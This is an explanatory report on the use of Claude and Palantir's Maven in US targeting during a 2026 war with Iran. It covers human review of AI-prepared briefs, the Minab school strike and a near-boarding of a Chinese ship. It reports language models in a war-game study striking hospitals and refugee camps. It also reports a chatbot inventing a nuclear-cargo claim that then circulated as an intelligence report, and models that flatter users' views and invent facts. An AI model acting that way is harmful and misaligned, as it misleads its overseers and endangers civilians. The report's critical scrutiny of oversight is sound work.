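The court cases concerned what the Pentagon and Anthropic could know about Claude as a product. Once the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, military staff had to decide whether particular targets were right, using material that Claude and other parts of the Maven Smart System had helped to prepare. US commanders say a person makes every such decision. How much protection this gives depends on what that person can see and how long they have to look at it.

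### What reaches the person who approves a strike

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said early in the war that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot at and when. He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours, and sometimes days, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz, which was relaying Al Jazeera. A Bloomberg journalist described Claude's role in similar terms in an NPR interview excerpted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The journalist had heard that Claude could help with "everything short of sign-off" on a target, including the choice of weapon.

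Both statements are about who decides, not what that person has read beforehand. The BBC reports that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs, which then went up the chain of command. Its source had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven but may never have worked with the briefs, so "often" needs some caution. A single page has room for a conclusion and a few supporting facts. A commander can ask for the file behind it, but will seldom have a reason to if the page is clear and well written.

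An analyst lower down can see more, including the image behind a detection and the reports that an assistant cites, but may not look at them. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* says operators are increasingly clicking "accept" without seeing what the machine is surfacing or why. It gives no numbers and names no unit, so it doesn't show how common this is. The piece introduces an interview with Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven*. She says the military knows that these models tend to flatter the user's view, escalate, show bias and invent facts, but that "they do not yet have sufficient fixes".

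### A thousand targets in a day

According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from Maven. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports the same first-day figure and more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week. Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" bombing that opened the Iraq war in 2003.

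CSIS also calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison. If the Iran campaign was about twice the size of the one in 2003, the earlier campaign would have struck about 500 targets a day, whereas a tenfold increase implies 100. Cooper may have meant bombs or aircraft, while CSIS may have meant the number of targets that staff can process. Neither comparison isolates the effect of software, because a thousand strikes in a day also require many aircraft, missiles and crews.

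Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to an average of one every 86 seconds. This figure measures only how often strikes took place, not how long anyone spent considering each target.

Staff prepare many targets long before a war, through deliberate targeting. The published figures do not separate the first 1,000 targets into prepared and new ones. The first 1,000 took one day and the second took several, so the military may have begun with a long list and then had to find more targets as the war went on. A shortage of aircraft or weapons could also explain the slowdown.

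People also work in parallel. If, for illustration, 800 of the targets came from lists and staff found the other 200 during the day, ten teams sharing the new ones would have had 72 minutes per target, and two teams about 14. The military has not published how many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign, so nobody can work out the review time from the strike count.

The count may also understate the reviewers' work, because it includes only targets that the military struck, and a careful reviewer also spends time on nominations that are never struck. Target files prepared in advance still need review on the day of the strike, because a file that was correct when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by then. Investigators of the Minab school strike have had to consider this possibility.

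### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known staffing figure for Maven comes from Army exercises, not from Iran. CSIS quotes an assessment of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which the assessment says many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000.

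A time-critical targeting cell handles targets that will soon move or disappear, such as a missile launcher on a truck. Its performance depends mostly on how quickly it can turn a detection into an attack and how many targets it can handle at once. The comparison therefore concerns speed and output per person. The passage CSIS quotes gives no rate of wrong identifications for either cell, so it does not show that 20 people with Maven make as few mistakes as 2,000 people without it.

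The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work. The figure of 20 includes only people in the cell, but a cell can also rely on people who work elsewhere. Maven also shifted some of the searching that an analyst would have done in 2003 to the engineers who trained its detectors. They do this work beforehand and are not present when a detector makes a mistake.

An exercise is easier than a war in several ways. The organisers know where the targets are, and nobody has to worry about families living next door to them. The exercises also took place before Claude reached the classified networks, so Claude was not what allowed 20 people to match 2,000.

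By spring 2026 the Army was also reporting shorter times. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes African Lion, a large exercise in Morocco, where staff in Agadir used Palantir's software to direct forces hundreds of miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Collecting information probably took up much of the time in the older process, so the approver may have lost little time to think, but the approval still had to take less than three minutes.

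### Checking a summary against itself

A reviewer's value depends on whether they can find out that the system is wrong. The following invented numbers illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 target nominations and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. One reviewer compares each nomination with independent evidence, such as the original image and a recent report that the system did not use. This reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so 10 wrong targets remain. Another reviewer, given the same 1,000 nominations, sees only the system's summary. This reviewer catches 20 percent of the errors, such as a date that makes no sense, so 40 wrong targets remain. Both reviewers have approved or refused every nomination, so a record of either one's decisions would show a human check on all 1,000.

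The second reviewer may be as careful as the first, but the check is not independent, because the reviewer relies on the same incomplete evidence as the system. In the invented case of the road-repair crew, someone who read the assistant's paragraph ten times would have found nothing wrong with it, because the search had left out the one report that identified the vehicles.

Adding reviewers helps only if they bring more evidence. If a second person with separate evidence also caught 80 percent of what was left, 2 of the original 50 wrong targets would remain. If both people read the same summary, the second might notice only the odd dates that the first had noticed, and 40 would remain. A target normally passes through vetting, validation, legal advice and a commander's approval. These are formally separate checks, but if everyone works from the same paragraph, they come close to being a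 single check.

Finding independent evidence takes time, and a fast campaign leaves less of it for each nomination. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 nominations require 500 hours of work, or 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. If reading the summary takes two minutes, the same nominations require about 33 hours, which two people could cover in a day. A headquarters that has reduced its cell to 20 people will find it hard to do proper checks on a busy night, even if every officer prefers them.

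The example leaves out the opposite mistake. A reviewer who rejects a correct nomination may leave an enemy missile launcher free to fire, which can also kill people. More suspicion therefore only partly solves the problem, and reviewers also need evidence that helps them tell good nominations from bad ones.

### Asking a machine to support a suspicion

Andrew Moore, Centcom's first adviser on AI, has described how the way a person asks for evidence can make that evidence worse. His example appears in a Persian-language article by the Young Journalists Club, *Centcom's warning shows the danger of artificial intelligence*. The Club is an Iranian state news outlet openly hostile to the US military, but the example makes sense regardless of who reports it.

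A service member suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby might be linked to military activity. The service member asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea rather than test it. Within seconds the system could return 15,000 items that seem to support it, though the house may still be the wrong target.

The system can make a suspicion look well supported without inventing anything, simply by following its instruction to collect whatever fits and leaving out whatever does not. Constant surveillance of any neighbourhood will turn up a lot that fits, because black pickups are common and people visit houses. The Young Journalists Club adds that 15,000 items are not 15,000 independent confirmations, since many may repeat one source or depend on one another. An analyst might once have spent a day looking for support, found three weak reports and begun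 to have doubts. A list of thousands makes the analyst more confident, although it may contain no more real information.

In this form of dependent checking, the analyst introduces a mistake and the software returns it with references. The mistake would be especially hard to detect further up the chain of command, because a brief reporting 15,000 supporting items could be accurate in every sentence. A commander would need to see the analyst's question to discover that nobody had looked for contrary evidence.

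According to the same article, Moore told Federal News Network in October that AI's speed should give people more opportunity to use their judgement. He does not conclude that the military should avoid AI, but he wants people to examine the chain of evidence and consult independent sources before the final decision. An analyst could begin by asking the system what else might explain the truck, or which reports suggest that a family lives in the house, and such a request also takes only seconds.

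### Experiments on people who receive advice from AI

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The opposite tendency, to reject a suggestion even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion. Researchers have tested both in settings that resemble military work.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received a suggestion from either a human or an AI adviser and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the excess levelled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a new tool might leave them trusting it too much.

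The participants came from the general public, and the field has changed quickly since this early study. The advice they received was only a suggested label for an aircraft, with little reason to believe it beyond the adviser's reputation. A language model can also give reasons and cite reports, and the experiment did not test whether this makes people check more or less.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. The military participants judged more accurately when to rely on AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It concludes that armed forces that want AI will not necessarily adopt flawed systems, and that training in decision-making and in AI can lower the risk.

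That is a useful correction to the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a screen shows them, but it applies most directly to reviewers who have evidence of their own. Automation bias means giving too little weight to what one can see, and training can teach people to resist it. A reviewer who has only the system's summary, however well trained, cannot know about a report that the search left out. An academy is also calmer than an operations centre on the first night of a war, and people's habits may change by their two-hundredth target of the week.

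The same paper acknowledges that automation bias is not the only danger when militaries adopt these systems. Some mistakes would result from decisions higher in the organisation rather than from a person at a screen, and the paper suggests testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such an experiment might give several people the same summary, tell them that their commander wants a hundred targets by morning, and count the errors they let through. This would be closer to the conditions of a targeting cell than testing each person alone.

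### A test of what the models propose

The number of errors that reach a reviewer depends partly on the model. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models choose targets without human review. The study covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, but not Claude. All three companies have since superseded these models.

Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air conflict, all played by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and strikes on 15 kinds of target. Five of these were military, five civilian and five "dual-use", such as a bridge or power station that serves both soldiers and civilians. A separate program summarised what had happened and began the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations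 with each model, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Every model sometimes attacked purely civilian targets, a category that included hospitals and refugee camps. The law of war forbids this under the principle of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
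|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

With only 30 simulations for each model, some of these differences could be due to chance. Only LLaMA and Gemini differed significantly in their average number of civilian strikes, and no models differed significantly in dual-use strikes. The region made no clear difference to how often the models attacked civilians.

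Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each kind of strike would kill, using the average death toll of three real attacks from the previous ten years. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a residential city as 221. Across all three models, the average estimate for a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from about 17 deaths in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five. These are rough values for comparing models and do not predict casualties.

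The test probably made the models look more dangerous than they would be in a headquarters. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The simulation had no lawyers, no list of forbidden targets and no uncertain intelligence, and no humans played it for comparison. The models were also playing governments at war, whereas Claude in Maven appears to have been used much of the time to find and summarise information. As Drinkall says, the results illustrate a risk and do not forecast how a model adapted for military use would behave.

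Two of the findings still bear on human review. First, the worst choices were rare. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take at most 252 actions per simulation, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of the maximum and Gemini's were less than half a percent. A reviewer who has approved a hundred reasonable suggestions in a row will find it hard to read the next one with the same suspicion. Second, expected harm increased over time. If a real planning tool showed a similar pattern, an officer who tested it for only the first hour might judge it sensible before the expected harm rose.

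Drinkall concludes that when a military chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. The person approving a strike usually does not make that choice and may not know which model helped write the brief.

### The case for more and better data

The military argues that people judged targets badly when they could not see the information they needed, and that Maven lets them see more of it. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Even a mediocre detector is better than leaving nearly all of those images unseen, because an image that shows a school near a target can't help if nobody opens it.

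Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Centcom spokesperson, told Manson that in the Iran campaign AI did the initial screening of incoming data, which let analysts concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Drew Cukor's estimate that his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data shows how software might leave more time for independent checking. In a ten-hour shift, 97 percent would leave 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, analysts would have five hours. An analyst who had previously handled one target per shift could then handle ten and still give each 30 minutes. At twenty targets, each would get 15 minutes, less than the 18 minutes before Maven.

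The same software can make review better or worse, depending on whether commanders spend the time it saves on checking, on more targets or on a smaller staff. The public figures for Maven are about more targets and fewer people. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement, but it gives no error rates to support the claim about rigour and judgement.

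The Iraq war provides some support for the military's view that delay is dangerous. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, recalled that intercepted intelligence in Iraq once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to find a target. After operators and engineers redesigned the process together, it took about a minute. In 16 hours, a fighter can leave a house and a family can move in, so faster intelligence can protect civilians as well as help kill the intended person.

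Alexander expects engineers to eliminate invented answers eventually, but he thinks bad source data will always remain. He believes the best way to detect it is to have trained people who can say "Let me check that". They would need something to check it against, so a fast connection helps much less when it gives the analyst only a summary of an intercept instead of the original.

### The hearing of September 2026

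On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard evidence on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three witnesses from research institutes or universities and two from human rights organisations. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the commission did not hear the military's case from those who would make it most fully.

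Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She pointed to Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems at once could spot a wrong suggestion and intervene before it caused harm.

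Her point was that a record of approval looks the same whether an officer studied the evidence for an hour or clicked after five seconds. Officials who cite the approval step therefore don't answer critics who ask how carefully officers reviewed the targets. She did not claim that officers in the Iran campaign had approved targets blindly, and the hearing produced no evidence that they had.

The commission had opened with a story from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A drone above the street would have recorded two men firing a machine gun from a car, and a summary describing this would have been correct but would have left out the panic Ellison saw. The story shows what a second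 source of evidence can add. It does not show that soldiers on the ground generally judge better than analysts with a screen, and frightened soldiers have also shot people at weddings and checkpoints.

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers pay too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said a small change in the input can make a statistical system give a very different answer. This makes review harder, because a good answer about one convoy is weak evidence that the system will be right about a similar convoy the next day. The West Point experiment supports his call for more AI education across the forces, with special training for people who work on targeting and intelligence.

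Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can help verify intelligence and notice changes in imagery, and people set the rules before any system runs. If commanders have decided that a certain number of civilian deaths is acceptable for a target, the software works within that limit, and a reviewer who catches every factual error will still approve strikes that kill civilians. Mysyshyn made a related point about systems built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make a person a lawful target. The software would not correct that assumption, and a reviewer who shared it would not notice anything wrong.

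Mysyshyn wanted the military to test these systems under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt them. Such a test could replace the invented catch rates in the example above with measured ones. Testers would put known errors into a batch of nominations, give staff the screens and the few minutes they would have in a war, and count the errors that got through.

Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data on the thousands of strikes and verifying that they had hit their intended targets. A Defense Department inspector general's review had raised concerns in May. Military Times reports that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and ended funding for a platform that managed the data, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting. Without data on its strikes, the military would have trouble learning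 its error rate and would not know whether faster review was letting more mistakes through.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties also cover AI. The law that mandates the report does not specifically require the department to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence. To comply, officials would need to know which parts of a target file were written by software and what the person who approved the strike could see.

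## Tracing an error: the Minab school strike and a near-boarding at sea

On the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Later that spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo, but officials caught the mistake in time. The Pentagon has published no findings on either incident, and most of what the public knows about their causes comes from anonymous officials talking to journalists.

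### The strike and the official responses

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on February 28, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities put it at 168. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an Iranian announcement that at least 110 schoolchildren died, 66 boys and 54 girls, although these add up to 120. An internet blackout made the numbers hard to check from outside Iran.

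Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* concludes that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. If so, the missiles probably went where planners had sent them, and the error was in the choice of target.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. In July Trump still doubted that anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there".

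On September 17 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes an 18-page, non-binding report that also covers a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Investigators can find that a state failed in its duty to check without knowing which person or program made the mistake. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

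### A database entry that nobody corrected

The school building was once inside the IRGC compound. A wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

The US military's targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

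The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. Congress's audit office found in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as authoritative. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating the database's outdated entries for several thousand targets there, and the critical information took more than a year.

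Iran's navy had received less attention. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for MIDB, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries such as China and North Korea. So when Trump made the Iranian navy a main target, planners had to use a part of the database that analysts had probably neglected.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times also found that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because the wall and the pitch were visible in 2018 and should have appeared in a picture taken in early 2019. The picture may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them, or the people who looked at it may have seen a walled yard and had no reason to think it was a school.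 The image and its date would settle this.

Early sources disagreed about what the military had thought the building was. One told reporters in March that it was an approved target identified as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and a third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

### What officials say about Maven

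No published finding establishes that AI selected the school. The first accounts mostly blamed human error, including Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Its main example, as summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), was that analysts missed changes in satellite images. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data programs were to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. None of these accounts describes anyone asking Claude about this site.

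In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had played a larger part. The site, still classified as an IRGC facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken hours. Some people at Centcom relied on the system too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

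The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because in both, people failed to correct an old label and approved the strike. Maven's recommendation may have been little more than a sorted list with naval sites near the top. If so, the software ranked the building sensibly given its wrong label. In the September account, some users were also wrong about what the software checked.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir has employees with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, so it was well placed to hear what users assumed, although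 those employees' job is to keep the software running.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but whether its absence in February was a defect depends on what the Pentagon had ordered and what Palantir had told users.

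The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, some staff were counting on a warning that others had already dismissed. It could also have been a separate system whose alerts never reached the people working in Maven. The Pentagon had not released its review as of late November 2026, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

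### The records that would settle the question

On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. A yes or no would explain little, because "Maven" covers detectors, databases, language models and rankings. The table lists the records that would give a fuller answer and who probably holds them, inferred from how the system is organised. Some of the records may not exist.

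| Record | What it would settle | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry for the site, with the date of every edit | When anyone last checked the label | DIA |
| The 2019 remark and notes from later reviews | Who knew about the changes and whom they told | The agency that ran the separate tool |
| Images in the target file, with capture dates | Whether a careful viewer could have seen a school | NGA and Centcom |
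| Detector output | Whether a computer-vision model labelled the building | NGA, with a copy in Maven |
| Language-model prompts, search results and answers | Whether a model described the site, and from which documents | Centcom or Palantir's environment, if anyone kept them |
| Ranking inputs, rules and software version | Why the site became a first-day recommendation | Centcom and Palantir |
| Warnings displayed, and who dismissed them | Whether staff knew the data was old | The operator of the target-development platform |
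| Drafts and edits of the target file | What analysts added or removed | Centcom |
| Legal review | What the lawyers had read | Centcom's legal staff |
| Approval, with the page or screen the commander saw | What evidence the commander had | Centcom |

Nearly all of this is secret, and the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies control it. Palantir could not publish its part without permission, and Anthropic would probably have nothing to publish even if someone did use Claude.

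The House Democrats' letter had no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents from inside the department. Journalists and human rights groups can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified material. The UN mission cannot force the Pentagon to hand over anything.

Admiral Cooper ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. He told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Bloomberg reported in June that the investigation had reached Centcom for review in April, so the Pentagon could answer many of these questions without a new inquiry.

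### Four possible causes and their traces

The public evidence best fits the explanation that old data caused the strike. If so, every log after the database entry could look normal. The target file, the ranking and any summary would all show the site as belonging to the IRGC, because they all relied on the same entry. An investigator would find the fault only by comparing the entry with something outside the system, such as the school's website.

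A detector's mistake would appear in the log as a new label, attached to a particular image and a box around the building. If a detector had first proposed the site, there would be no older entry for it. The Minab site already had an entry, so nobody needed a detector to find the building. A detector could still have contributed, for example by correctly marking military vehicles in the compound next door, which a hurried analyst might have taken as confirmation.

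With a language model, the investigator would compare what the model received with what it wrote. If a search returned a report that mentioned a playground and the model's summary left the playground out, the investigator could find the omission only if the log kept the search results as well as the summary. The analyst's 2019 remark was in a tool with no link to the targeting database, so a model that searched only that database could have accurately summarised everything it found and still called the school a naval facility.

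A human decision might appear as a user's name beside a dismissed warning, or as a target that skipped a review. The doctrine Bloomberg reviewed makes target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence, optional for the joint force commander. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but that alone does not show that anyone looked at a new picture of this target.

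Other decisions would leave no trace in Maven. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Officials also decided not to involve these specialists in planning, and none of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. A log of the target's progress would not show that their review was missing unless the software had required their approval. The order to prepare an overwhelming first day, which officials said shortened the time for finalising targets, would also be recorded outside Maven, if at all.

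Overreliance on software is especially hard to detect from a log, because a careful approval and a careless one look the same there. An investigator can ask officers what they assumed Maven had checked, so the anonymous officials who described the inquiry may know things that no log contains. But they may also have reasons to emphasize time pressure, staff cuts or Palantir's product rather than their colleagues' mistakes.

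Even complete records would not let anyone divide the blame into percentages. The strike would probably not have happened if someone had copied the 2019 remark into the database, heeded the warning or searched for the school online, so each omission can fairly be called a cause.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the second error in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The exact date is not public. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the many later articles mostly repeat its account, so they add little confirmation.

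Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

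CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The secret material suggests a government system, because a public chatbot cannot search classified databases, although an analyst could have broken the rules and pasted secrets into one. The underlying model might be much the same either way. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes a former senior official who called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The published accounts do not name the model, so engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could have read about the mistake without knowing whether their own product had made it.

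The second use of AI may have made the first mistake more dangerous. Someone who read a surprising claim about nuclear components in a chat window might have asked for the source. Once the claim was in the standard format, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

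Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They then called off the operation. Their reason for re-examining the report is not public. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unknown which checks the report had passed, or whether the analyst knew about the chatbot's mistake.

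CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the systems, there was no single standard for checking AI-generated information. The second look may therefore have depended on one careful officer rather than a required step.

### Why officials caught one error and not the other

Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and could have led to a conflict with China, so senior officers had good cause to reread the evidence. The school, by contrast, was one of more than 1,000 first-day targets. This difference is a plausible explanation for the second look, but it remains a guess because the actual reason is unknown.

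The errors also entered at different points. The ship error arose between the source material and the finished report, so an officer who went back to the intelligence on the manifest could see that it did not support the conclusion. At Minab the source itself was wrong. An officer who compared the target file with the official database would have found that they agreed, and might have felt more confident. Catching that error required a new photograph, the 2019 remark or a brief internet search.

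Some targeting experts hope that software can do part of this work by comparing military records with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. In June, the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents. Such a check might have flagged the school, but it would have been little help with the ship, because maps do not show what a ship is carrying.

Outsiders can attribute the false report about the ship to the chatbot because officials traced the mistake and people who knew about it told CNN. Investigators have also traced much of what happened at Minab, but the public has only fragments of their work from anonymous sources. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, so an independent investigator testing what the software did with the site would need the February version and its settings as well as the records.

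## Removing Claude from Maven, and the contracts with other developers

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Officials first had to find every place it was used, and they spent much of that time asking contractors where it was. The Pentagon says it has finished removing Claude. People familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI have contradicted parts of that account, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has signed agreements with other developers. OpenAI says its agreement lets it watch for misuse, which Anthropic could not do.

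### The search for Claude

In early March, Reuters reported in an article carried by CNA that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Connecting a different model would stop Claude from answering analysts' questions, but the prompts written with Claude Code would remain until somebody rewrote them. Those prompts are ordinary text and may contain no sign that Claude was used to write them.

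Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sent the detailed instructions on March 6. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work and certify that they had complied. Only Davies could grant an exemption, for critical missions that had no alternative. One person interviewed for The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) expected a flurry of waiver requests and said companies might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

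On April 2 Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline from September 2 to September 29. The new memo no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products and report back by August 1, about five months after the original order.

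The contractors reported through an online form. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often subcontract to one another, so an end user may not know that an application relies on Claude. For example, a maintenance-planning product might send its text to another company's summarising service, which calls Claude. The contractor selling the product could honestly report that it did not use Anthropic.

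Other people knew where Claude was but had reasons to delay removing it. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were using Claude to create workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. An inventory that relies on such people will probably be late and may be incomplete.

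The Marine Corps announced its decision sooner. On March 20 Colonel Arlon Smith told the defence publisher Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. A service can tell its own staff not to choose Claude, but commands share data and dashboards in Maven, so a Marine might still have read a summary that another command's tool had generated with Claude.

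### When the use of Claude ended

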